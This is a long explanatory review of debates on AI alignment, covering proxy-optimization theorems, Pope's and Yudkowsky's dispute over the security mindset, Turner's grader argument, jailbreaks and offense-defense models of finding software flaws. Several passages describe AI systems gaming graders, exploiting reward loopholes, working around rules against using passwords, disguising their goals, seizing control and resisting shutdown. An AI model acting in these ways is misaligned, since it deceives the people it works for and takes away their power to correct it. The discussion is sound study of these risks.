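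"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends posts or videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true value is the sum of the four. People's attention is limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy that the system optimizes. As the system optimizes the proxy, true value rises, levels off and then falls, eventually below its starting level. This happens whichever two attributes go into the proxy. If none of the four can drop below zero, the highest possible true value is 20, with 5 of each. Maximizing the proxy instead gives about 7.1 of revenue, 7.1 of engagement quality and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

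For any level of true value, however low, a second theorem gives two conditions under which a robot that fully optimizes an incomplete proxy will end up below that level, whatever method it uses and whichever attributes the human mentioned. The first is that any large enough change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or bad (formally, that a certain set of states is *compact*). The second is that some unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor, so that it can get very bad before it stops getting worse.

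Among all the possible states that meet the chosen level, one has the highest proxy score. If the floor is low enough, the robot can beat that score by reducing the unmentioned attribute a little further. Any state with a higher score must, by definition, fall short of the chosen level, so a robot that keeps raising its score will leave the acceptable states.

### Neth's objections

The philosopher Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that it identifies when proxies fail. He points out that a proxy need not leave anything out. People may include every feature they care about but weigh them wrongly, or they may score something they don't care about because it usually accompanies something they do. The theorem about floors still covers the second case, since its proof never assumes that people value what the proxy rewards, but the model does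 not directly cover wrong weights. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe another kind of error, giving a simple example in which slightly confusing means with ends causes severe misalignment.

In the factory example, an objective that includes all three uses of labor can still push some of them to extremes, depending on the form of its error. If the objective triples the weight on the square root of output, the optimizer settles on about 8.2 units of output and 0.9 of each of the others, which is worth 4.77. That is worse than the starting point, but none of the three has fallen to zero. If the objective is instead a plain sum in which a unit of output counts for 1.1 and a unit of maintenance or clean-up for 1, all ten units go into output, as they would if the other two were missing from the objective. This is because maintenance and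 clean-up don't become more valuable in the sum as they become scarce.

Neth also argues that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. In his example, true value is the sum of two features, happiness and beauty. Neither can go below zero, and 2^happiness + 2^beauty can be at most 20. Optimizing happiness alone ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. That is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each, worth 6, but a slight gain for someone who started with 2 of each, worth 4. The condition holds in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. It is also too strong because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, even though proxies can go wrong in such a world too.

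He proposes a simpler test, which he calls Actual Balance. It is met when some unmentioned feature is above its floor today and every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. If so, optimizing the proxy to the end must leave people worse off than they are now. The factory meets the test from its original position, because the best it could do without clean-up is 5 units each on output and maintenance, worth 4.47, which is less than its original 5.41. But if the factory had begun with 1 unit in each use and seven workers idle, its value would have been 3, and even the lopsided final state would have been an improvement.

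The pessimists' argument works only if there is at least one thing that an AI system's objective neglects, that its search would use up, and that no gain elsewhere could replace. Breathable air is an obvious candidate, and so is human control over the future. It is less clear whether most of what an objective leaves out, such as the length of a queue or the color of a bridge, meets these conditions. Neth finds it plausible that something does because the present world is at least somewhat well rounded. He also stresses that all these results describe where optimization ends up, not how long it takes to get there.

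### What might prevent it

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies and a combination of them. One is to hold the attributes the proxy leaves out at their current levels. If clean-up has to stay at 4 units, a system optimizing a proxy for output and maintenance can only divide the remaining six between those two, and the best division gives 3, 3 and 4, worth 5.46. This prevents a terrible outcome, but it also keeps the system from reaching the best split. It is hard to do in practice because nobody has a list of the attributes to hold constant, which is also what caused the problem.

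The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. The human watches what happens and at regular intervals either gives the robot a new objective or switches it off. This guarantees nothing if the robot may destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, since the only safe choice would then be to switch it off at once. So the model also assumes that the robot wastes nothing. Each new objective should then include the attributes that would currently add the most true value for the resources they use. In the factory that means output, until output has caught up with the other two. Each step is an improvement as long as the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and does not prevent them from changing its instructions. Under these conditions, the argument's fourth premise, that nobody corrects the problem in time, is false.

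Combining the remedies works even better. The human lets the robot trade only between the most and the least valuable attributes at the margin and holds everything else fixed. The factory goes from 2, 4 and 4 to 3, 3 and 4, then to 3.5, 3 and 3.5, and approaches the even split. In the model this always leads to the best possible state. But Neth points out that the human has to know how much each attribute matters at every step, and people use proxies because they can't measure that. He prefers the more modest rule of stopping when things get worse and then looking for a better proxy. That requires people to notice the decline, which is hard if the harm is delayed or has several possible causes.

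Russell proposes changing the machine's objective. In an *assistance game*, a robot's job is to bring about what a person wants. She knows her preferences but the robot does not, so it has to learn them from what she does and says. Russell reports that such a robot will generally avoid changing attributes whose value it does not know, and has an incentive to let people switch it off. This resembles holding the unmentioned attributes constant, but the restraint comes from the robot's uncertainty, so nobody has to list the attributes. The results depend on assumptions about what the robot initially thinks people might want, and people's behavior is often a poor guide to their preferences. For example, a machine that treated every move by a losing chess player as deliberate would conclude that she wanted to lose.

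### Modest targets

Russell's argument seems to need an objective that is never satisfied. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, tested this with a system that makes widgets. It could make 10 in the conventional way, 15 by working efficiently or 30 with new methods. It could dominate the industry and make 10,000, or take over the world and make 10⁶⁰. A system that wants as many widgets as possible will prefer the last option. If it only has to make 15, it could apparently work efficiently and leave everything else alone.

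Armstrong found that this holds only in a world without accidents. Let the system's score be minus the square of its distance from the target, so that making exactly 15 scores zero and any other number scores less. When deliveries arrive late and machines break down, the number of widgets varies, and the expected score becomes

expected score = −(variance of the number made) − (average number made − 15)²

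The system can reduce the second term to zero by doing its job, but the variance remains. To lower it, the system might build spare capacity, take over its suppliers or remove people who could interfere. It now pushes the variance, rather than the number of widgets, to an extreme.

But the gain from doing so is limited. If production averages 15 with a standard deviation of 2, the expected score is −4, and perfect control of the world would raise it only to 0. Keeping a modest stock of spare parts might halve the standard deviation and raise the score to −1, which is three quarters of the possible gain. A system whose objective included even a small penalty for disruption would probably stop there. Without such a penalty, it would still have a reason to continue, so a modest target greatly weakens the pressure toward extreme methods but does not remove it.

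### Caution under uncertainty

*AGI is likely to be cautious*, a post about artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), objects to Russell's claim on different grounds, arguing that a system would set the neglected variables to extreme values only if it knew its environment perfectly. A system that wanted to make as many paperclips as possible would have to consider the whole future of the universe. If it turned the solar system into paperclip factories, it might discover too late that unknown physics made this a poor plan, or that the factories' energy output had attracted a hostile civilization. Because it could not undo such a step, it would do better to learn more first and keep its options open.

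The author admits that this probably would not make human survival more likely. The system could store human DNA in case it ever needed people again, so eliminating them would not be irreversible from its point of view. Readers raised further problems. Learning about the universe also takes resources, perhaps a telescope far larger than any that people have built, and the system would need some assurance that nobody on Earth would switch it off in the meantime. It could gain that assurance by taking control without killing anyone, and then decide later whether people were worth keeping. A reckless system might also defeat a cautious one.

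One reader complained that the post did not engage with the optimization result. The author replied that textbook optimization lets a solver set a variable to any value at any time, whereas in the real world some states cannot be reached from others and some mistakes are permanent. That is a fair point about how a system gets to its final state, and it matters most in the near term, because a cautious system would give people longer to notice and correct a problem. But such caution protects only what might turn out to be useful to the system, so in the factory example it would be a reason to keep some clean-up equipment in storage but not to clean.

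All of these arguments concern a system that optimizes an objective. In his 2024 talk, Russell said that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do not optimize a fixed objective, because developers train them to imitate what people write. He was still worried, because people pursue goals and a good imitator of people is likely to acquire goals too. He gave the example of AI systems that try to persuade users to marry them. He fears that such a system would pursue human goals for itself instead of helping people achieve theirs. This is a different danger from neglecting a variable. People who want something usually care about many other things, and a system that copied their goals might also copy some of that restraint.

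## The view that trained AI systems are not hostile searchers

The arguments so far concern systems that search hard for whatever scores highest. Developers don't write such a search into a language model. They start with a network that has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and show it examples. After each batch they change the weights slightly in whatever direction would have improved the network's score, a method called gradient descent. The resulting system has certain tendencies, which may or may not include searching. Some researchers therefore think the comparison with computer security is misleading, because security work assumes an enemy and a training procedure is not one.

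### A procedure that does not adapt

Quintin Pope stresses that the laws governing training are not "thinking back" at the developers, as an attacker would. A company that blocks 99% of new attacks on its network will soon block almost none, because attackers learn which ones get through. But a training technique that produces a system with acceptable values 99% of the time will do just as well the next time, because gradient descent does not look for ways around it. Pope considers such a technique very nearly a full solution.

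Someone who fires random attacks at the 99% filter has a 63% chance of getting through within 100 attempts, and someone who learns from the failures needs fewer attempts to reach the same odds. A company that trains one system with the 99% technique runs a 1% risk, and no opponent is pushing that figure up. But companies train many systems, and over 50 training runs with independent failures, the chance of at least one bad system is about 40%. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how much harm one bad system can do before people switch it off. Garrabrant would not accept even the 1% risk if the whole world were at stake.

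A commenter on *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* takes a position between Pope's and Yudkowsky's. Suppose developers rely on a detector to catch any system that starts to work against them. While the system is still harmless, nothing is trying to defeat the detector. But if the detector misses a system by bad luck, that system may then resist correction. The commenter concludes that the detector must fail very rarely, even though no enemy is looking for its failures. The argument assumes that AI improves gradually, and the commenter would be much less optimistic about sudden jumps in ability.

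Pope also thinks that neural networks differ from the things security experts protect. Engineers can swap neighboring layers of a network, or join the front half of one network to the back half of another, and often lose little performance. Doing the same to a cipher would produce nonsense or, worse, a cipher that leaks information. He rejects comparisons with rockets for similar reasons. He thinks security thinking seems strange to newcomers because most fields are unlike security. The layer experiments are good evidence that networks tolerate crude changes, but weaker evidence about the dispute itself, because Yudkowsky is concerned with rare flaws that a search selects, and a system can survive many random changes and still have a few of those.

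### Exploiting a gap without hostility

Training is itself a search, as a critic pointed out in an exchange with Pope. It moves through possible programs and settles on one that does well on the scoring rule and examples the developers supplied. If a program that cheats does better than an honest one, training will tend to favor the cheat. Developers therefore need to ask in advance which programs their rule favors, and this is much of what Yudkowsky means by a security mindset. Pope and the critic agreed that training is not an enemy but that a badly trained system could become one. They disagreed about how many combinations of scoring rule and examples lead to a safe system, and the critic thought most would not.

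A system can cause this sort of harm without being hostile. A chess program might adjust how it explores future moves, keeping the changes that lead to better play. One change happens to use so much memory that other programs on the same computer crash, which leaves the chess program more processing time. It wins more games, so the change is kept, even though the program has no information about the other programs. A skeptic can correctly reply that this example depends entirely on how one operating system allocates memory. A programmer could also prevent the crashes with a memory limit, without any general theory of optimizers, but would have to think of the limit first.

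Pope accepts that stopping AI systems from gaming their instructions is the central problem. He thinks researchers have made enormous progress on it, mostly by starting from models already trained on a great deal of text. In an experiment he cites, researchers gave versions of the language model RoBERTa a limited set of examples that fit both a grammatical rule and a superficial shortcut. The examples were equally ambiguous for every version, but those trained on little text beforehand tended to learn the shortcut, while those trained on much more tended to learn the grammar.

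Pope's advice for the rest of the problem is not to reward a system for doing bad things. He applies this to one of Yudkowsky's favorite examples, the human taste for ice cream. Natural selection favored people who sought out sugar and fat because these foods helped them survive, and it produced people who love a dessert their ancestors never ate. Pope says people develop this preference only because the brain's reward circuits respond when they eat ice cream. He admits that his advice is hard to follow, because developers now often train a second model to assign the rewards and nobody knows exactly what it rewards. One reader objected that developers can withhold reward only for actions that come up during training, while the argument from optimization pressure concerns actions that don't.

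### Attacks from users and attacks from within

Some people "jailbreak" chatbots by writing prompts that trick them into breaking their developers' rules. Pope wrote in 2023 that all the hostile effort in these attacks comes from the users. He observed that ChatGPT does not try to jailbreak itself or steer ordinary conversations toward ones in which it could misbehave. When he asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 about jailbreaking, they favored resisting it.

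Pope concludes that a well-aligned system need not withstand every possible input. Extreme pain or starvation could probably make any decent person do something terrible, but we don't conclude that nobody is decent. He thinks what matters is whether a system moves toward or away from situations that would break its values. People try hard to avoid torture, and an AI system that valued its own good conduct would likewise try to protect it. The models' answers are weak evidence that they have such a preference, since their developers trained them to give such answers. The observation that ChatGPT left ordinary conversations alone is stronger evidence, because it concerns the model's behavior with millions of people.

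But it concerns a chatbot that answered one message at a time. A commenter replied that this could change once a model pursues a lasting goal. Suppose an assistant has to finish a software project over several weeks, and its training discourages it from using passwords that nobody gave it. Sooner or later, using such a password will be the quickest way forward, and the assistant, rather than a user, would then look for a way around the rule. Developers have since given models long tasks like this, and in experiments on reward hacking, some have exploited loopholes that no user pointed out.

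The reply assumes that the assistant sees the rule as an obstacle. If the assistant cared about not using other people's passwords, as most employees do, it would have no more reason to get around the rule than they do. So a persistent goal is dangerous when the system holds it much more firmly than the limits on how to pursue it.

Pope had also mocked the security mindset by inventing a parenting book on how to provably ensure that children have exactly the goals you intend. A reader who lived with three small children replied that Pope should look into childproofing. Parents do search the house for anything a toddler could swallow or pull over, but childproofing deals with what a child can reach, and nobody expects it to give the child good values. Pope's joke was about values, and there he has a point, although parents have a great advantage over AI developers because their children start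 out much like them.

Pope grants that a bad enough failure would create a real adversary, the misaligned system itself. That system could not, however, sabotage the earlier research that might have prevented it. Like Yudkowsky, Pope wants developers never to build a hostile system, but he expects this to be much easier than Yudkowsky does.

### Maximizing well and turning malicious

A critic in the comments on Arbital's "AI safety mindset" page separated two assumptions that the security comparison tends to conflate. Archived copies leave the comments unsigned, but the writer was very probably Paul Christiano, who had long-running disagreements with MIRI like those the comments describe. He did not consider AI safe. In a debate elsewhere on Arbital, Christiano (2015) told Yudkowsky that he might in some sense be the more pessimistic of the two about controlling AI, and that his optimism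 came from faith in humanity and in the AI community.

One assumption is that "your maximizers might maximize really well". Anyone who builds a system to maximize a quantity should plan for it to succeed, including by means nobody foresaw. The critic found this intuitive and easy to defend. The other assumption is that whenever developers use gradient descent to do something impressive, they may end up with a malicious superintelligence. He called this much more speculative and did not want arguments about it to distract people from the modest one.

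The two correspond to different kinds of accident. In one, developers optimize a system for X, get X, and regret it. The delivery program that sends vans across the thin ice is an example, since it does exactly what its engineers asked. In the other, developers optimize for X but get a system that pursues a different goal Y, which happened to go along with X during training. For instance, a route program might learn to keep the dispatcher from complaining, which it does in training by finding quick routes but might later do by hiding delays. The thousand-option example shows how selection makes the first kind of accident likely, but not how often training produces a system with a goal of its own.

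The critic thought most serious people would agree that the second accident is possible, and perhaps even that it usually happens. He doubted that preventing it resembles working against an intelligent opponent. Yudkowsky's side had said repeatedly that the aim is not to build an adversary, but had not explained why that task should resemble fighting one.

Yudkowsky replied that developers get Y by default. A system trained to play Go first pursues some goal related to Go, and it takes work to bring that goal close enough to winning. Natural selection optimized people for passing on their genes, yet people need technical training even to understand that criterion. To make the connection with cryptography that the critic had asked for, he argued that a sufficiently advanced system that wants Y may deliberately behave as though it wanted X. Developers who had fixed every difference they noticed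 between X and Y would then be like a programmer who had fixed every security hole she knew about. They would still have to show that the remaining differences were small.

This explains well why the two problems might resemble each other, but it gives little indication of how often the resemblance will matter. The Go program's goal was close enough to winning that the difference did no harm. To disguise its goal, a system must have a goal that extends beyond its present task and understand its situation well enough to know that a disguise would help.

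Pope thinks that training a system on an objective almost never produces a system that wants that objective. Language models predict text but show no sign of wanting to, just as water runs downhill without wanting to be lower. Human brains predict what the eyes will see next, he argued, yet nobody has ever thought of sitting in a dark room to make the predictions more accurate. At least one reader replied that he had thought exactly that, and Pope conceded that he had overstated the case, though he still considered such desires rare. If he is right, a system is less likely to seize its own reward signal. But Yudkowsky also believes that trained systems will not want what developers trained them for, which is why he worries about what they will want instead. He and Pope disagree about whether that is likely to be something people can live with.

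The critic also disagreed about which problems to work on first. Some alignment proposals would fail for practical reasons, for example because they make AI systems a hundred times as expensive to run. Others are practical but look alarming to someone with a security mindset. He preferred to work on the practical obstacles first and become stricter about security once researchers knew which approaches could work. He guessed that this would have been the right order in the early days of cryptography too. This order works only if there is time for the stricter stage, and he found forecasts of progress too rapid to allow it implausible.

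### Caring about the work or about the grade

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, agrees that a strong search will find whatever fools its scoring rule, but he takes this as an objection to particular designs. In an essay with Garrett Baker, he explains the objection with a story about a boy who keeps getting into trouble at school. His mother could raise him to want to work hard and behave well, or to want whatever *she would rate* as working hard and behaving well.

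At first the two boys behave alike. Then the boy who wants high ratings from his mental model of his mother notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher, and that the model rates plans slightly higher if they keep him near the gym. He studies a little less and spends a little more time there. Much later, when he is vastly more intelligent, he discovers that the model returns a rating of ten million, instead of the usual eight or nine, if he scribbles certain symbols on an unused blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees. He then has a strong reason to do this. The other boy is equally intelligent but values hard work, so he has no reason to scribble on blackboards. He would also try to keep his values from drifting, since he would work less if they did.

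The same effect makes heavily optimized proxies unreliable, and decision analysts call it the *optimizer's curse*. It is mild in ordinary life. Suppose several plans are equally good and the errors in their ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the top-rated of five plans will look about 1.2 points better than it is, and the top-rated of a million only about 4.9 points better. Turner gives the example of choosing among three research projects while grumpy about one of them. He might choose badly, but he does not expect the mistake to kill him. The blackboard plan is worse because its rating is unrelated to its merits, and a search through enough plans for the highest rating alone will eventually find something like it.

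Turner uses *grader* for anything that rates the plans, even a formula that the system can't tamper with. He points out that the problem doesn't depend on how complicated the goal is. A superintelligent system that searched all possible plans for the best rating would find a way to fool the grader whether the goal was making diamonds, petting dogs or planting flowers. He infers that the fault lies in a design that sets one part of the system to fool another. Making the grader more intelligent doesn't help much if the part that proposes plans improves at the same rate and knows how the grader works.

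*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* draws a similar contrast by considering a search through possible futures for the one that most impresses a human judge. A truly good future would probably lose to one designed to impress, because the inhabitants of the designed future would display their happiness for possible observers, which happy people don't normally do.

An agent with values of its own still has to judge which plans fit those values, and its judgment has flaws. The boy who values hard work must have some idea of what counts as hard work, and a wide enough search might turn up strange activities that fit his idea but that his mother would not recognize as work. Turner replies that the boy does not search for whatever most strongly activates his concept of hard work. Instead, the boy considers a few plans, predicts what they will lead to, and rejects those in which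 he slacks off. Turner grants that nobody can avoid the optimizer's curse completely and claims only that it need not be severe. But a system useful enough to run a research program would have to choose very good plans from very many, so it remains unclear how far it could limit its own search.

A more practical difficulty is how to raise the right boy. Developers train AI systems by rewarding them with ratings from people or other models. Turner doesn't object to using a grader as a teacher, as long as the system doesn't end up caring about the grader. But the two boys behave identically when they are young, which is when their mother has the most influence, and she would need to know their motives, which their behavior doesn't reveal. Turner also admits that things could still go wrong with the boy who has his own values, depending on what those values are.

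### What systems learn from human text

In pretraining, the early part of its training, a language model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Yudkowsky often describes human minds as a small region in a vast space of possible minds, so that a mind chosen from elsewhere would be utterly unlike ours. Pope replies that developers do not choose from that whole space, because they use only a few learning methods that work well. These methods resemble what the brain does, with a great deal of prediction and a little reward, and the training data come mostly from the same collections of web pages. Pope also argues that training explores few directions. He cites a method that could confine a network of about 30 million weights to a space of 40 dimensions or fewer, though he notes that ordinary training is less restricted.

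If this is right, what a system does in an unforeseen state is not a random draw from everything it could do. The thousand-option example assumed a system that optimized only its score. A system that had learned human concepts might recognize that the five worthless options are bad, much as a new employee recognizes a bad idea that is not in the manual. Similarly, a program trained on a few thousand accounts of people falling through ice might evaluate the lake road differently.

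Pope uses the same reasoning against a test that Yudkowsky proposed, in which an AI system must duplicate a strawberry and do nothing else of consequence. He thinks it is far easier to train a system toward goals that people often demonstrate, such as being helpful, being honest or supervising AI systems. Nobody has ever demonstrated duplicating a strawberry, so he would train a system on those broader goals first and then direct it to duplicate one.

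Training on human text also affects Yudkowsky's argument that human values are too complicated for a simple objective to capture. GPT-4 can judge whether an outcome is good or bad about as well as an average person and explain why. Perhaps developers could use the judgments of a model like GPT-4 as the objective.

Turner's argument shows what would be wrong with doing that directly. A model that answers such questions is a grader, and a strong search for the outcome it rates highest would be a search for whatever fools it. GPT-4 may judge the outcomes people normally ask about quite reliably and still be useless at judging one that a superintelligent system designed to impress it. A system can also know what people value without caring about it, as a con artist does with his victims. Proponents of the pretraining argument usually concede this, but add that a system that already has the right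 concepts is much easier to teach. That seems fair, since training can strengthen a concern for something only if the system can represent it.

Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* gives an older answer to arguments of this sort. It discusses a network trained to tell photographs of camouflaged tanks from photographs of empty forest. In the well-known and possibly invented story, the network instead learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the photographers had taken the tank pictures in cloudy weather. Nothing in an image's pixels marks it as a positive example. It is positive only relative to some concept, and many concepts fit the same pictures. Yudkowsky was responding to a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to reward AI systems for making people happy, and that proposal prompted his example of the tiny molecular smiley faces.

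Pope also disputes the smiley-face example. He doubts that Hibbard's scheme would work, but he thinks Yudkowsky's objection assumes without proof that a system trained with smiles as its reward would come to maximize smiles. In his view, reward shapes a system's habits, and the effects depend on what the system already knows and what it was doing when the reward came. The dispute over pretraining is therefore about how many concepts still fit the evidence after a system has been trained on most of what people have written. A network trained on only a hundred photographs may well confuse tanks with weather, but a modern model already has separate concepts of tanks and clouds, so that mistake is much less likely. Subtler mistakes remain possible, such as learning "what a reviewer would approve of" instead of "what is right".

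An AI that resembles people could still be dangerous. Another of Pope's readers was not reassured by a scaled-up, almost human mind that makes every important decision, because people behave badly at extremes. A different reader suggested that a system with humanlike motives might be more willing than a paperclip maximizer to make people suffer. These objections do not revive the idea that an AI's motives are a random draw. They raise more familiar worries, which people have at least some experience in handling because they have had to limit the power of other people.

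### What each side would expect to see

Pope and Turner would expect attacks on AI systems to keep coming mainly from people. If a system did exploit a loophole, they would expect to find that its training had rewarded similar behavior, and that the behavior would fade once the developers corrected the reward. On their view, models with broader knowledge should misread their instructions less often. A technique that worked on one generation of systems should need adjusting for the next but rarely stop working altogether.

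Yudkowsky would expect closing one loophole to lead to a similar one. He would also expect systems with long-running goals to start working around their limits when no user has asked them to, and more of them to do so as they become more capable. He would predict that alignment techniques that worked on weak systems will fail once a system can reason about those techniques.

Both views allow for good behavior in the meantime, since a system will behave well if it shares its developers' goals, or if it doesn't share them but knows that someone is checking. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that their critics offer no standard argument they could answer, only stories that can't be proved false. The three founded Mechanize, a company whose work some of those critics say will destroy the world. One reader objected that it is unfair to insist on empirical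 evidence alone when the other side has given other kinds of reasons.

The complaint is strongest against the prediction of extinction, because nobody would survive to confirm it. The earlier steps are easier to test. Researchers can put a system in a situation it believes is real and unobserved, leave a loophole open, and see whether the system exploits it and reports doing so. If capable systems regularly behaved worse when they thought nobody was watching, that would be strong evidence against Pope's view. There would be similarly strong evidence against Yudkowsky's view if they passed up useful loopholes over long tasks, in many settings their developers had never trained them for. Christiano's distinction also allows for a mixed result, in which systems often exploit gaps in their scoring rules but seldom hide it. That would be a reason to assume that maximizers maximize well, but the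 malicious agent would remain speculation.

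## The view that defenders search for flaws too

If an AI system looked for gaps in its objective, its developers, outside auditors, users and governments would also be looking for flaws to fix, increasingly with the help of AI. If these defenders find a dangerous option first, they can remove it or at least watch for it. Someone can therefore accept everything Yudkowsky says about strong searches and still doubt the argument's last premise, that nobody corrects the result in time.

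### One gap against all of them

Security experts often call their work unfair because an attacker needs only one gap, while a defender has to close them all. Suppose a house has 20 windows and its owner forgets to lock each one 5% of the time, independently of the others. On about 64% of nights, at least one window will be unlocked, and a burglar who tries them all will get in.

The argument from optimization pressure leaves out the advantages AI developers have as defenders. They have the system before anyone else does, and they can run thousands of copies of it in invented situations and examine the network's inner workings. If a version turns out badly, they can change it and test again, or decide not to release it. They can also use other AI systems to look for flaws, so progress in AI improves their search as well as the attacker's.

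Defenders can sometimes prevent flaws instead of searching for them. In *Security Mindset*, a security professional describes spending years trying to eliminate whole classes of flaws by making it impossible for programmers to introduce them. For example, a common type of memory error disappeared from web applications once programmers no longer managed memory directly. He found solutions like this for only about 80% of the flaws in web applications, and he doubted that the approach would suit AI research. He also guessed that very few substantial programs could survive a year with a million-dollar reward for breaking them.

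The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has suggested a more hopeful comparison with people, who often optimize against each other without deeply understanding one another, yet keep each other in check fairly well. He thought this balance might be preserved step by step as AI systems become more powerful. But he accepted the argument from optimization pressure for a superintelligence vastly smarter than people, and he said he was confused about the whole question.

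Someone replied to Shah that human and superhuman opponents differ mainly in how bad it is to lose to them. Resisting either takes the same kind of robustness, but people usually survive being outwitted by other people. Shah thought this made sense. Swindlers fool their victims, but courts and banks catch up with many of them later. This works because no swindler is far ahead of everyone else and no single fraud is final. Shah's step-by-step proposal would need both conditions to stay true of AI.

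### Ten flaws

Whether more searching helps the attacker or the defender depends on how much of it both have already done. Suppose a program has ten flaws. An attacker and a defender each find any given flaw with the same probability *p*, independently of each other, and the defender fixes every flaw she finds. The attacker can use a flaw if he finds it and she does not, which has probability p(1 − p). So the chance that he holds at least one usable flaw is

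1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker holds a flaw the defender missed | Average number of such flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61% | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 61% | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 9% | 0.1 |

If each side has a 0.1 chance of finding any given flaw, they seldom find the same one, so nearly every flaw the attacker finds is still open. At 0.5, the attacker finds about five flaws, and the defender has missed about half of them. At 0.99, the attacker finds almost every flaw, but the defender has found almost all of them too.

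The averages in the last column follow the model from Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019). They assumed that the number of flaws each side finds grows in proportion to its effort until none are left. More investment on both sides then favors the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call *offensive-then-defensive scaling*. They also calculated how much an attacker must invest to expect one flaw that works. If the defender finds five of the ten flaws, the attacker needs to find two. If she finds nine, he has to find all ten, and if she finds all ten, no amount of effort is enough.

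The computer scientist Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that finding and fixing flaws does little good, because attackers would rarely have found the same ones. The model supports him at the top of the table, where both sides find few flaws. If the attacker finds each flaw with probability 0.1, a defender who improves from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the risk only from 61% to 57%. But if the attacker finds each flaw with probability 0.9, a defender who improves from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the risk from 61% to about 9%. Judging defensive work by its early results would therefore lead people to give up too soon.

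The table assumes that the two sides are equally good at searching, which might not hold for an advanced AI system and the people checking it. But an attacker who searches better than the defender adds little risk if the defender is thorough. Against an attacker who finds all ten flaws, the risk is 65% if the defender finds each flaw with probability 0.9, and 10% if that probability is 0.99. The risk would be almost as high against an attacker who is only as good at searching as the defender.

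The number of flaws matters much more. If the program had 1,000 flaws and both sides found 99% of them, the attacker would almost certainly find one that the defender missed. Both sides would have to find 99.99% to bring the risk back down to about 10%. Large programs have far more than ten flaws, and nobody knows how many an AI system has, or even how to count them.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also found that the defender gains if the two sides tend to find the same flaws. If a system has ten flaws and both sides use an automated tool that finds the same five, the attacker has nothing the defender missed. If each side instead had an independent 0.5 chance of finding each flaw, the attacker would have a 94% chance of finding at least one the defender missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that optimized tools might find the same flaws more often than human searchers do. But this protects the defender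 only if her tool is about as good as the attacker's. An attacker with a better tool may find every flaw she finds and others she misses.

### When extra effort never favors the defense

Garfinkel and Dafoe explain why the balance eventually tips towards the defender with the example of a country that builds a wall along its border. Half a wall is of little use because invaders can go around it, so a complete wall is much more than twice as useful. In 1940 the German army went around the Maginot Line, which France had not extended along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the French would plausibly have fared better if both sides had had twice the resources.

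This depends especially on the defender being able to cover every point, and on a fully covered point withstanding attack. They doubt that missile defense meets the first condition. Suppose each interceptor stops its missile 80% of the time. If ten missiles face ten interceptors, two get through on average, and if 100 face 100, 20 get through. Unless the defender can fill the sky with interceptors, adding weapons on both sides lets more missiles through.

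Software meets both conditions fairly well, since a programmer who corrects a faulty line closes that flaw for everyone who installs the update. An AI system's behavior fits them less well, because training a model out of a bad habit only makes the habit rarer in situations like the ones it was trained on. An AI agent that acts in the world also keeps meeting new situations, so there may be no fixed list of points to cover.

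Pope and Yudkowsky disagree about whether trained systems look for gaps, and the usefulness of a fix that covers 80% of cases depends on who is right. If Pope is right that they don't, the fix should prevent roughly 80% of incidents. If they do, a capable system will tend to end up in the 20% of cases the fix misses. The argument that defenders search for flaws too is therefore stronger for the software around an AI system, such as its permissions and logs, than for the system's own tendencies.

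History might show whether attackers or defenders usually win. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that the balance between them has been fairly stable, citing the rate of deaths in conflict, which shows no clear long-run trend despite enormous changes in weapons. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* grants that the missing trend hints at some kind of stability but objects that deaths do not measure the balance. For example, there is hardly any defense against a large nuclear attack, yet no country has launched one since 1945, because those who could do so fear retaliation. Such deterrence would not protect people against a system that had nothing to fear from them.

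### Project Glasswing

The largest test of AI-assisted defense so far, Project Glasswing, began in April 2026. Anthropic considered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking to release publicly, but it gave about 50 organizations early access so they could find flaws in their own software. It also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start before similar models became widely available.

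Defenders have found many flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after about a month the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated as serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. By October, the reported total for April to July was at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic thought the true figures were much higher, because only some partners had answered its survey.

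Fixing the flaws has been much slower than finding them. On a public dashboard for open-source software, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 possible flaws by November 2. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, many without outside review, and knew of fixes for 629 of those, or about 12%. Maintainers are often volunteers, and as early as May some had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

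In the ten-flaw example, the defender fixed everything she found. Suppose instead that she finds all ten flaws, but each has only a 12% chance of having been fixed. An attacker who finds each flaw with probability 0.5 then has a 99.7% chance of finding at least one that is still open. This overstates the risk in Glasswing's case, because many reports were recent and Anthropic normally withholds the details while maintainers work on a fix. Still, by the spring, finding flaws was no longer the main limit, and Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it would steadily shift its support towards fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

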